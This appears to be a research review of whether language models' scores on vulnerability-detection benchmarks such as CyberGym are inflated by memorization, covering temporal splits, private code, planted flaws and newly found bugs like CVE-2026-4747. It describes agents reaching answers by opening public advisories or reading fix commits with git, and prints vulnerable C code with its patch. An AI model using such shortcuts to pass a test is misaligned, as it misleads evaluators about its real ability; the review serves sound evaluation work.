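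*PentestEval* illustrates another statistical problem, which is that tasks from the same system tend to be easy or hard together. It tests nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the stages of a simulated attack on a web application. Its 346 tasks come from only 12 simulated systems. When the models had to list a system's weaknesses, the average overlap with the experts' list was 0.61 for one system and 0.05 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. If the hardest systems happened to be in the recent group, scores would drop sharply for reasons unrelated to memory. A significance test that treated the 346 tasks as independent would make that drop look far more certain than it is.

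### Looking up the answer during the test

A temporal split assumes that a model knows nothing about flaws disclosed after its cutoff, but an agent with internet access can look them up. This can raise scores on both old and new cases. It is most misleading on the new ones, because high scores there look like evidence that the model can find flaws without relying on memory.

In three of *MobileCybench*'s successful runs, the agent opened the public advisory for the vulnerability it went on to name. *PentestEval* instead makes such lookups part of the task, with one stage devoted to gathering known weaknesses from public sources. This is realistic because human testers do the same, but a model can score well at that stage without remembering the CVEs or discovering the flaws itself.

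Xiong and Zhang turned off web browsing where they could, because an agent might find the benchmark's answer key or the commits that fixed the flaws. To test the effect of browsing, they ran Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands on 50 harmless test programs from the OWASP Benchmark. It correctly dismissed the false alarms for 43 of them without a browser and 41 with one. The browser didn't help in this sample, but the test involved only one model, and the prompts didn't encourage it to search for published answers. An agent stuck on a hard case may have more reason to search.

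CyberGym's agents may also have had some internet access. In one successful run that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 installed a missing tool for viewing binary files, which usually requires a connection. There is no sign that the agent looked up the flaw in that run, but an agent that can download a tool may also be able to download the patched version of the program and compare it with the vulnerable one.

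An agent can sometimes find the fix without going online. Programmers usually copy a project with Git, a tool that stores every recorded change. If a tester copies the whole OpenSSL repository today and switches to version 1.0.1f, the files on display are the vulnerable ones, but the later commits are still on the disk. Two commands are enough to find and display the Heartbleed patch:

```
git log --all --grep="heartbeat"
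git show COMMIT_ID
```

The first command lists commits whose messages mention the heartbeat feature, including Henson's fix. The second, given the ID of Henson's commit, prints the lines that commit changed. In CyberGym's terms, the agent would have moved from level 1 to level 3, where the tester supplies the patch.

Testers can prevent this by giving the agent only the files from the vulnerable version and blocking its internet access. They should also search the record of each run for advisory pages, CVE numbers and commands like these.

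### Why fixed benchmarks stop working

A temporal split only works if the benchmark contains vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training cutoff. The latest vulnerability in CyberGym dates from April 21, 2025. Wang and colleagues ran the split only for models with more than 50 vulnerabilities after their cutoff. Four models qualified, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest success rate in their main comparison (17.9%), was not among them. Its cutoff was in March 2025, so CyberGym could contain only a few weeks of vulnerabilities disclosed after it.

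For models released in 2026, the number of clean CyberGym cases depends on how long before release their training data ended. That gap was about two months for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten months for GPT-4.1. If newer models fall within the same range, a model released in January 2026 could still have a few clean cases, but one released after February 2026 would have none. Developers have continued to report CyberGym results for new models, including versions of Claude, Kimi and GLM. For most models released in 2026, a temporal split can no longer show how much of the score comes from memory.

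A newer benchmark doesn't necessarily measure any drop much more precisely. Of the 500 flaws in Priyanshu and colleagues' localization test, only 21 were disclosed in 2026. If a model solved about half of those, the 95% interval for its score would be roughly ±21 percentage points.

One remedy is to keep adding new vulnerabilities, for example every month, and score each model only on those disclosed after its training cutoff, but usable cases accumulate slowly. CyberGym's 139 newest cases cover a little under nine months, or about 16 a month after the researchers removed unclear and duplicate ones. At that rate, collecting the 290 cases needed to reliably detect a halving of GPT-4.1's score would take about a year and a half. By then, developers would have released models with cutoffs after many of those cases were disclosed.

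Drawing on more sources would help, because OSS-Fuzz mostly finds memory errors in C and C++ programs. But each month's batch would still differ in difficulty, so scores from March and September wouldn't be comparable unless the tester ran the same models on both batches. Rerunning older models can also help detect memorization. If one model's training data ended in January 2026 and its successor's ended in June, only the successor could have trained on a batch from March. If the successor's improvement over the older model is larger on that batch than on an equally hard one from July, which neither could have trained on, the extra improvement is a sign of memorization.

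## Do models do worse on private code?

A temporal split can rule out memory of a CVE, but the model may still have trained on the vulnerable code. Private code avoids both problems. If a company has never published a product's source code, security reports or fixes, none of them should be in the training data, whatever the model's cutoff. A little of the code may still be there, because commercial products use public libraries and sometimes contain copied open-source code, but there will be no public explanation of a flaw that only the company knows about.

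### 100 public flaws and 35 private ones

The most direct comparison is *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical University of Munich and the German company CQSE. The researchers tested five models on 35 flaws in Teamscale, CQSE's tool for monitoring code quality, which is closed-source and has over 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. CQSE tracks these flaws in internal tickets, and they have no CVEs. For comparison, the researchers used 100 flaws from CWE-Bench-Java, a public benchmark, each with a CVE and each from a different open-source project.

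For each flaw, the model received the complete, still-vulnerable versions of the files that the real fix later changed. It had to list any vulnerabilities and name the methods (Java's term for functions) that needed fixing. A flaw counted as found if at least one reported vulnerability included a method that the fix had changed. A reported vulnerability that included none of those methods counted as a false alarm. For example, the fix for CVE-2018-1002201, which let a malicious ZIP file write outside its target folder, changed only the method `process`, so a model had to name `process` to get credit.

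All five models did worse on Teamscale. Each cell gives the public score, then the private one:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.28 | All three |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39, 0.26 | 0.74, 0.57 | 0.51, 0.35 | Precision, F1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.76, 0.57 | 0.71, 0.51 | Precision, recall |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.26 | 0.51, 0.32 | None |
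| o3-mini | 0.62, 0.36 | 0.68, 0.46 | 0.65, 0.40 | All three |

Average precision fell from 56% on the public code to 34% on Teamscale, and average F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.37. The models were no more cautious on Teamscale, where they averaged about 1.4 scored reports per flaw (recall divided by precision), compared with about 1.3 on the public code. A larger share of their Teamscale reports pointed to the wrong methods.

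Dozono and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of contamination, but a significant gap could also mean that the private flaws were harder to find.

### The public flaws split at 2023

The researchers also divided the public flaws by the year of the CVE, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onward. F1 was lower on the newer group for all five models:

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | F1, before 2023 | F1, 2023 onward | p |
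|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.051 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Across F1, precision and recall, only three of the 15 differences were significant: o3-mini's F1 and recall, and GPT-4o's recall. GPT-4o found 11 of the 19 newer flaws. At its success rate on the older ones, it would have found about 15, so the difference in its recall comes from about four flaws.

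The split between older and newer CVEs also doesn't match the models' training cutoffs. All but one of the 19 newer CVEs date from 2023, so the training data of both Claude models could have covered at least 18 of them. The other three models' training data could have covered most of them if the CVEs were spread evenly over the year. The two models with the earliest cutoff had the largest drops, which is consistent with memorization. But Gemini's cutoff is only a month later, and its recall was the same in both groups.

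Dozono and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They give two reasons why this split by date may not remove contamination, and both apply to other such splits. The vulnerable code may be older than its CVE, and newer code may resemble what models have already learned because AI assistants helped write it. That resemblance may make the code easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily make the flaws easier to find.

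Some evidence suggests that new repositories contain material that models have already memorized. *BenchChecker* looked for signs of memorization in 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, after the reported cutoffs of the three models it tested. It flagged 68 to 82 repositories per model, or 12% to 14%, and suggests that new projects reuse older code and documentation. Its threshold would flag about 29 repositories by chance alone, so the real share is probably closer to 8%.

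Even on the newer public flaws, the five models averaged an F1 of 0.48, 11 points higher than on Teamscale. Remaining contamination could explain the gap, but so could differences between the two sets of code.

### Other explanations for the gap

Dozono and colleagues describe their work as a case study and warn that Teamscale could be an outlier. All 35 private flaws come from that one product, whose developers write in a fairly consistent style. If that style or the product's subject matter is hard for models, all 35 results are worse for the same reason, as with tasks from the same system in *PentestEval*. The study can't show how much scores normally vary between projects, because each public project supplied only one flaw.

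The two sets also reflect different reporting practices. The public flaws were important enough to get a CVE, and all belong to four well-known weakness classes, such as path traversal and cross-site scripting. The private ones come from internal tickets, which the researchers could sort only into two broad groups, access control and injection. They put path traversal under access control. A public flaw in that group might therefore be a missing check for `..` in a file name, while a private one might be a page that the wrong users can open. To find the second kind, a model has to know who should have access, and the files may not say. (The average drop was larger for access control than for injection.)

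Teamscale's flaws may also be harder because its developers review each other's code and use automated security scanners. Those checks would catch many of the easy flaws before anyone wrote a ticket. The researchers also dropped 20 of the public benchmark's 120 projects, some because their files were too long for the models, and this may have removed some of the harder cases.

The scoring could also produce a gap. If the files in each case contain 40 methods, a random guess would be right 10% of the time when the fix changed four of them, but only 2.5% of the time when it changed one. It would therefore be easier to score well on public projects that mix security fixes with other edits than on code from a company that keeps its fixes small. The study doesn't compare the size of the fixes in the two sets.

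A conventional code scanner can't memorize flaws, so testing one on both sets of code would help to separate these explanations. Suppose it found 50% of the public flaws and 35% of the private ones. The private flaws would then appear to be harder, and 15 of the 22 points by which the models' average recall fell could be due to difficulty. This would be a rough correction, because flaws that are hard for scanners aren't always hard for language models. Renaming the public code would also help. If the models' public scores then fell most of the way to their Teamscale scores, memorization would be a more likely cause.

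### Remembering a flaw and knowing the project

A model can do better on public code without having memorized any CVE. It may have been trained on thousands of programs that use the same web framework, and so can identify which functions receive user input and where the permission checks normally go. In Teamscale, it has to infer this from internal code that was not in its training data.

Most evidence for this kind of familiarity comes from tasks other than finding vulnerabilities. *Breaking the Silence* (2023) cites work by Siddiq and colleagues in which models did much worse on projects from SourceForge, an older code-hosting site, than on projects from GitHub. Both sites are public, so the difference may reflect how much code from each site the models had read, though the projects may differ in other ways. Dozono and colleagues cite a study by Ahmed and colleagues in which models completed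 and summarized public and private code. The models did worse on private C++ code but showed no significant difference on C#.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie apply the idea to newer models in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security. They predict that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview will do best on widely used open-source software and worst on software such as medical device firmware and regional banking systems. The essay has no test results to support this.

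Whether familiarity counts as inflation depends on how people use the score. A model's familiarity with the Linux kernel helps someone who wants to scan the kernel but not a bank that wants to scan its own software, so a score from public projects could mislead the bank even if the model had memorized no vulnerabilities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that developers tune their systems to a public benchmark by using it repeatedly, a third possible source of a public-private gap. It recommends a matched control, a set of unreleased tasks as difficult as the public ones. The 35 Teamscale flaws are unreleased, but nobody has shown that they match the public ones in difficulty.

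### Private code and the models of 2026

The models in the Teamscale study date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. Two companies have tested 2026 systems on their own code, but neither ran an equivalent test on public code.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), a study done at Airbnb, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on confirmed vulnerabilities in the company's software. In one test, the agent reviewed the code change that had introduced a flaw, and GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57% of 40 flaws (95% interval, 42% to 72%). In the other, the agent searched the repository as it stood just before the fix, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% of 49 flaws (56% to 81%). A second agent judged whether each finding would have led to a fix.

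These results show that current models can find many flaws they are unlikely to have read about. They can't show how much public scores are inflated, because all the flaws come from Airbnb. The 57% may also be a little high, since the researchers had improved the prompt by studying earlier failures, and they mention overfitting as a concern. Outside bug hunters reported some of the flaws and could in principle have written about them publicly.

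Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 specialized agents running on several models. Microsoft tested it on StorageDrive, an unpublished device driver that it uses in job interviews and that contains 21 deliberate flaws. MDASH found all 21 with no false alarms in the one run reported. This result is strong evidence that MDASH can find flaws it hasn't memorized, unless former candidates have described the driver online. With only 21 cases, the true success rate could be as low as about 84%.

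Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It found 96% of 28 past flaws in one and all 7 in the other. Windows source code is private, but this test is a weaker control than StorageDrive because Microsoft announces security fixes publicly, and outsiders may have analyzed them. Microsoft also designed the agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, so knowledge of these flaws could have influenced the system even if the models had none.

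MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, lower than its scores on private code, so these results don't show the Teamscale pattern. But the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much. In CyberGym, the system is given a description of the flaw and must produce an input that causes a crash, while in the driver test it must find the flaws itself.

### Planting new flaws in real code

StorageDrive illustrates another control, which is to create flaws that nobody has published. A tester can also plant such flaws in well-known software, where the model may know the project but can't have read about the flaw. Suppose a model finds 60% of the published flaws in a set of public projects, 50% of equally hard planted flaws in the same projects, and 40% of equally hard flaws in private projects. Memory of the published flaws would account for about 10 points, and familiarity with the projects for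 another 10.

The largest test with planted flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional tools. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the competition, explain that the organizers made most of the flaws by hand to avoid contamination. The organizers also withheld the challenges from the teams until the final.

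The 86% reflects more than the language models' contribution. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams found 22 of the 29 that it missed, which is better evidence of what the models added. But 15 of those 22 were in challenges that supplied a list of recent code changes, which gave the systems a strong hint about where to look.

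Planting flaws can leave other clues. Some of the competition's flaws were backdoors labeled with the word "flag". Code changes that contained a planted flaw ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 to over a million. A system could have guessed from size alone whether a change contained a planted flaw, though there is no evidence that any did. An older automatic method, LAVA, inserts bugs that occur only when certain input bytes have a particular value, a pattern few programmers would write by accident. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that flaws inserted by a language model can bring sudden changes in style. It also points out that if a model finds a real flaw that was already there, the answer key counts it as a false alarm.

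Memory can still help with a planted flaw if the project is public. A model that had memorized OpenSSL's patched heartbeat function might detect a deleted length check because the code would differ from the memorized version. The competition's organizers based their flaws on historical ones, so a model might also have recognized the originals. Both effects would raise scores on planted flaws, so comparing them with scores on published flaws would understate the effect of memorization.

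In *GraftyVul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) tried to make planted flaws more realistic. They started with flaws that a security company had found in its clients' software. Language-model agents then added similar features, with the same kinds of flaw, to several open-source programs. Each of the 212 results comes with an attack that works on the altered program but not on the original. People correctly matched planted flaws to the ones they came from 59.5% of the time, about six times the rate expected by chance. The planted flaws therefore keep much of the originals' character, but a model that knows the host program may still spot the added feature. Ram and colleagues used the collection to test a repair tool, so there is no detection score yet to compare with scores on public CVEs.

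Because of such artefacts, results on planted flaws are weaker evidence about ordinary software. A separate review with the same short title, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), classes the competition's planted flaws as benchmark evidence and doesn't count them as proof of what a system can do on real targets.

Planted flaws can also end up in training data once their creators publish them. After the competition's 2024 semifinal, the organizers released an altered version of the web server nginx with details of its 14 planted flaws. *HonestCyberEval* (2024) used it as a benchmark on the grounds that it was too recent to be in the tested models' training data. Models trained since then may have been trained on those details. To prevent this, Dozono and colleagues keep the Teamscale flaws off the internet and share them only with individual research groups. But testing a commercial model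 means sending the code to its vendor, so even a private set stays uncontaminated only if the vendor keeps it out of later training.

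## Are newly discovered vulnerabilities free of memorization?

If nobody has published a flaw, a model has no published answer to memorize. Newly discovered vulnerabilities can therefore show whether a model finds flaws without having memorized the answer. However, a new discovery can turn out to be an unfixed copy of an old flaw, which the model may have memorized. New discoveries also don't show how much memorization inflates scores on old CVEs.

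### Old and new flaws in Firefox

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that by late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym. To make a harder test, they collected past CVEs in the Firefox browser and had the next model, Opus 4.6, try to reproduce them in old versions of the code. They describe the percentage it reproduced as high but don't give the figure. They weren't sure how far to trust this result, because some of the CVEs could have been in the model's training data.

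They then had Opus 4.6 search the current version of Firefox, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free bug, which three researchers confirmed. By the time they reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. It scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files in total, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports. These led to 22 CVEs, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

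This is strong evidence that the model can find serious flaws without a published answer, even in a program that people have tested heavily for years. The evidence doesn't depend on a training cutoff, and Mozilla, not Anthropic, rated the flaws' severity.

Finding 22 new flaws is much weaker evidence about how the model reproduced old CVEs. Suppose it reproduced 80% of them. It might have worked out all of those by analysis, or worked out 50% by analysis and remembered the other 30%. The new findings are consistent with both.

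To measure the inflation, the researchers would need the model's success rate on equally hard flaws it had never seen, which they can't calculate without knowing how many flaws there were to find. The model's 22 discoveries would be 44% of the total if the current version contained 50 flaws of the kinds it was looking for, but only 4.4% if it contained 500. The flaws left in current Firefox had also survived years of searching, which probably makes them harder to find than the average old CVE. On the other hand, the model could report any flaw in thousands of files, while in the test on old CVEs it had to reproduce particular ones.

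A better comparison would use Firefox flaws that other people reported after the model's training data ended. A tester could give the model the code from just before each fix and score its answers the same way as on the old CVEs. That would be a temporal split within a single project, and Ben Asher and colleagues don't report one.

### CyberGym's previously unknown flaws

Wang and colleagues found 34 previously unknown flaws while building and testing CyberGym, nine of them by accident. The agents were supposed to write inputs that crashed only the unpatched version of a program, but 759 of their inputs crashed the patched version. Of those, 35 also crashed the latest version. After working out the causes and removing duplicates, the researchers were left with nine new flaws. These nine had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

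The other 25 came from a deliberate search. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 received the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 found by both.

As with Firefox, nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, so these numbers can't show how much of a CyberGym score comes from memory. Wang and colleagues point out that the model with the better benchmark score also found more new flaws, and they take this as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable guide to real-world ability. GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a 300-case sample at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the full benchmark. But this compares only two models, and their ranking would be the same if memory had inflated both scores by five points.

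The agents also exposed 18 incomplete patches, in which the original flaw could still cause a crash after the developers' fix. One of these still affected the latest version of its project. (The paper's introduction gives 10 unknown flaws and 17 incomplete patches, probably because it counts this case as an unknown flaw.) Such a flaw is new in that its developers didn't know about it, but a description of the original bug gives away most of what is needed to find it.

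### A 2026 flaw with a 2007 precedent

CVE-2026-4747, in the operating system FreeBSD, is the clearest example of a new flaw related to an older one. It affects code that checks signatures on requests to a file server. FreeBSD (2026) announced a fix on March 26 and credited the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". According to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), Carlini later confirmed that the model was Claude Mythos Preview.

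The post calls Mythos Preview's discovery "just retrieval". MIT had fixed the same mistake (CVE-2007-3999) in 2007 in Kerberos, its system for verifying users on a network, and the post asserts that the fix was in the model's training data.

The two functions are indeed almost the same. Each rebuilds the header of an incoming message in a 128-byte buffer so that it can check the signature. Eight fields of four bytes each take up 32 bytes, which leaves 96 for the sender's credential. But the credential can be up to 400 bytes long, as MIT (2007) explained in its advisory. Both functions copied it with this line:

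```c
memcpy((caddr_t)buf, oa->oa_base, oa->oa_length);
```

A 400-byte credential therefore runs 304 bytes past the end of the buffer and overwrites other memory. MIT's fix added a check before the copy:

```c
if (sizeof(rpchdr) < (8 * BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT + RNDUP(oa->oa_length)))
    return (FALSE);       /* reject the message */
```

Here `rpchdr` is the buffer. For a 400-byte credential, the right side is 432, which is more than 128, so the function rejects the message. The version in FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c* lacked this check.

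The source files also confirm the shared ancestry. Both contain a copyright notice from the University of Michigan dated 2000 and a revision label for a file called `svc_auth_gss.c`:

| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Michigan revision | 1.28 (October 2002) | 1.27 (January 2002) |
| First affected release | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Year of fix | 2007 | 2026 |

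FreeBSD's copy carries the earlier revision number, so it probably came from Michigan's code rather than MIT's. According to FreeBSD's change log, Doug Rabson added support for this kind of authentication to the file server on November 3, 2008, fourteen months after MIT's fix. In *rpcsec_gss*, the commit that repaired the function, markj (2026) identifies Rabson's change as the origin of the flaw.

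### Was it retrieval?

The critics are right that the flaw descends from CVE-2007-3999, but that doesn't show how the model found it. MIT's advisory on the older flaw names the file and the function, gives both sizes and includes the patch. It has been public since 2007, so it could easily have been in the training data. But a model doesn't memorize everything in its training data, and flyingpenguin presents no test of whether Mythos Preview can recall CVE-2007-3999 and no record of what the model wrote during the search.

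The report that Carlini sent to FreeBSD, which Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* reproduces in full, offers slight evidence against retrieval. It doesn't mention MIT's version of the code or the earlier CVE. Carlini wrote that he felt uneasy because such a simple flaw seemed like "something that would have been caught". He suggested enlarging the buffer, while MIT had added a length check. If the model had recalled the 2007 patch, it might have suggested a length check too. But Carlini wrote the report himself, so it doesn't show what the model drew on.

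The agent could also have learned about the missing check without remembering anything. FreeBSD includes its own copy of MIT Kerberos, and the patched function was already in FreeBSD's *svc_auth_gss.c* before March 2026. If the version the agent searched contained this file, the agent could have noticed the difference by comparing the two functions. Only a record of which files it opened would show whether it did.

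Even if the model recognized the old flaw, finding it in FreeBSD was still useful. The fix was already public when FreeBSD added the vulnerable code, yet the flaw lasted more than 17 years. FreeBSD's log lists 80 changes to the file by October 2024, though some were only merges or formatting. Human security researchers also look for variants of known bugs in other programs, and they get credit for the flaws they find this way.

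Finding the copy also took more than remembering the original. The model had to locate the function in a large codebase, notice that this version lacked the check, and confirm that nothing else in FreeBSD limited the credential to a safe length. MIT's advisory included none of this because FreeBSD's copy didn't exist yet. But the discovery is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview could find an equally serious flaw without a precedent. A conventional tool that searches for copied code might also have found this one.

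Critics and Anthropic also disagree about how much Carlini helped the model. In the emails that flyingpenguin describes, he says he wrote a program to direct the model's search for vulnerabilities in Linux, then switched the target to FreeBSD. The model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. The blog post describes the choice of the authentication code as a human decision, but Carlini says he chose only the operating system. He also says the main achievement was the working attack that the model wrote afterwards. Remembering MIT's fix would have helped the model much less with the attack, because the attack depended on details of FreeBSD.

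### Small models given the same function

The security company AISLE tested whether detecting this FreeBSD flaw requires a model as strong as Mythos Preview. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models tested detected it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. According to flyingpenguin, that model was GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so its training data can't have included reports of the flaw, which became public in March 2026.

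However, AISLE gave the models the vulnerable code directly in its tests, often with hints about what to consider, so they didn't have to find the function themselves. In evelinag's (2026) forum thread about the post, one reader called the results "somewhat misleading" for this reason. Another replied that, as they understood it, AISLE's point was that a well-designed search program gives the model similar hints anyway.

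The result makes the retrieval theory less necessary. The small buffer and the unchecked copy are a few lines apart, and the mistake is a standard one, so a model examining the right function can probably work out the flaw from the code. Small models could also have memorized the 2007 advisory, but experiments outside security suggest that contamination helps them less than it helps large ones. The blog post's claim that cheap models can easily detect the flaw therefore undermines its claim that Mythos Preview must have retrieved it.

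AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tested six models on known flaws, including this one, and on patched code. Testing on patched code reveals which models flag everything. The follow-up reports that some small open models did surprisingly well.

*System Over Model, Tested*, by the outside researcher clearbluejar, then made the search more realistic. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B, used AISLE's program to scan about 50 files from the same part of FreeBSD. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a rerun raised doubts about that. A single run is weak evidence of how reliably a model would find the flaw.

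### Recall, recognition and discovery without a precedent

A correct report of a vulnerability can come about in three ways that matter here. The model may recall a published answer, recognize a copy of a known flaw in other code, or find a flaw with no close precedent. Each calls for different evidence:

| How the model found the flaw | What must be true | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
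| Recalled a published answer | Someone described this flaw in this program before the model's cutoff | The model can identify the flaw without seeing the code |
| Recognized a copy | Someone fixed a closely related flaw elsewhere before the cutoff | The model names the earlier flaw, or does worse when the resemblance is gone |
| Found it without a close precedent | Searches turn up no earlier fix for similar code | The model explains the flaw correctly and finds similarly unprecedented ones repeatedly |

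Opus 4.6 could have memorized old Firefox CVEs, but only a recall probe could show that it did. It could also have memorized a supposedly new flaw if somebody mentioned the flaw in a bug tracker or on a mailing list and nobody acted on it. Testers should search such places before calling a discovery new.

The model could have recognized CVE-2026-4747 from its resemblance to Michigan's code, but there is no direct evidence that it did. One experiment would be to rewrite the FreeBSD function so that it keeps the flaw but no longer resembles Michigan's code, then test whether the model still finds it. Another would test a model on many equally simple missing checks, half of them in code similar to other code that had been patched and half in code with no such precedent. If the model found 60% of the flaws with a precedent and 45% of those without one, precedents would account for about 15 percentage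 points.

On September 4, 2007, MIT released a patch that still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, the combined size of the eight header fields, and replaced it the next day. A tester could also apply that faulty patch to the FreeBSD function, where it would serve the same purpose as the misleading Heartbleed check described earlier.

A temporal split can't help in this case, because every current language model has a knowledge cutoff long after 2007. For a model whose training data ended in 2025, a split by CVE date would put CVE-2026-4747 in the supposedly clean group, even though a 2007 advisory contains almost the entire answer. Benchmark builders who want clean cases would have to check the date of each CVE and also search for earlier fixes in related code.

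Showing that a bug has no precedent is the hardest condition to meet, because no search covers everything. Two other discoveries by Mythos Preview may meet it. Anthropic describes the older one as a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, it is an integer overflow in the code for a feature of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Other operating systems have the same feature, so a tester would need to check whether any of them had ever fixed a similar mistake.

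The other candidate is a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. A programmer introduced the underlying mistake in 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 made it exploitable. Because the flaw depends on two changes in one project's history, a similar flaw is less likely to have been documented elsewhere, though one could still exist.

Nobody has published such a check for the 22 Firefox CVEs either. Firefox has a long record of fixed memory errors, so some of the new flaws may repeat old mistakes in slightly different code. Comparing each fix with earlier ones in Firefox and other browsers would show how many of the flaws have a close precedent. If most do, the model's success would be better evidence of its ability to find variants in public code than of how it would perform on a private program unrelated to any published code.

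## Are the best-documented weakness classes inflated the most?

Language models' training data contains much more about some kinds of flaw than others. Textbooks, courses and thousands of advisories explain SQL injection (CWE-89), in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command, and cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers. Path traversal and out-of-bounds reads are also well documented. If memorization increases with documentation, scores on these classes should be the most inflated.

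Inflation depends on how often the model saw the particular test case. From the many examples in a large class, a model mainly learns a pattern, which isn't inflation, though it is plausible that the best-documented classes are inflated the most.

### What CVE counts measure

Two public databases, GCVE (as of July 2026) and vuln.today, give these numbers of CVEs per class:

| Weakness class | GCVE | vuln.today |
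|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 23,004 | 40,108 |
| SQL injection | 9,759 | 13,669 |
| Missing authorization | 6,458 | 9,745 |
| Path traversal | 4,032 | 7,882 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 3,247 | 8,372 |
| Operating system command injection | 3,186 | 5,555 |

The two agree on the top of the list but not on the totals, and they put path traversal and out-of-bounds reads in opposite orders. Some of the uncertainty comes from labeling. MITRE, which runs the CWE catalogue, reports in *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) that badly managed privileges (CWE-269) had 219 CVEs in one year's data, but would have had 633 with its more specific subclasses included. Labeling also changes over time. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* shows a broad class of memory errors, CWE-119, shrinking in recent years while the narrower out-of-bounds write, CWE-787, grew. Older and newer bugs of the same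 kind may therefore be counted in different classes.

Even an accurate count of the CVEs in each weakness class would not measure how often a model has seen each flaw discussed. Ten thousand cross-site scripting flaws might each have only a catalogue entry, an advisory and a fix, while a model may have seen Heartbleed, a single out-of-bounds read, explained hundreds of times.

Few flaws in the biggest classes get that kind of attention. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, yet only seven cross-site scripting CVEs and four SQL injection CVEs were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The third and fourth classes had none. Exploitation is only a rough sign of publicity, but attacks tend to prompt news stories and technical write-ups.

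A well-documented class may also have less room for inflation. Inflation, by the formula from the leakage experiments, is the share of cases the model has memorized times the points that memory adds on those cases. Suppose a model always succeeds on cases it has memorized. If it has memorized 20% of the SQL injection cases but would find 80% of such flaws anyway, inflation is 0.20 × 20 = 4 points. If it has memorized only 10% of the access control cases but would otherwise find 30%, inflation is 0.10 × 70 = 7 points. The access control score is inflated more, even with half as much memorization, because the model would miss more of those flaws without it.

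### Public and private code, by group

The most direct evidence comes from the Teamscale study, in which Dozono and colleagues compared public flaws with private ones. They also split the results into two groups. Each cell gives F1 on public code, then on private code:

| Model | Access control | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58, 0.28 | 0.57, 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.40 |
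| GPT-4o | 0.80, 0.45 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56, 0.37 | 0.46, 0.15 |
| o3-mini | 0.69, 0.39 | 0.62, 0.43 |

On average, F1 fell by 27 points for access control and about 16 for injection, though GPT-4o improved slightly on injection. Dozono and colleagues suggest that the effects of contamination may vary by vulnerability type, even for the same model.

If these drops did measure memorization, they would count against the hypothesis, because the injection cases had the smaller drop even though they included the best-documented class, cross-site scripting. The public access control cases were all path traversal, which has less than a fifth as many CVEs as cross-site scripting in both databases.

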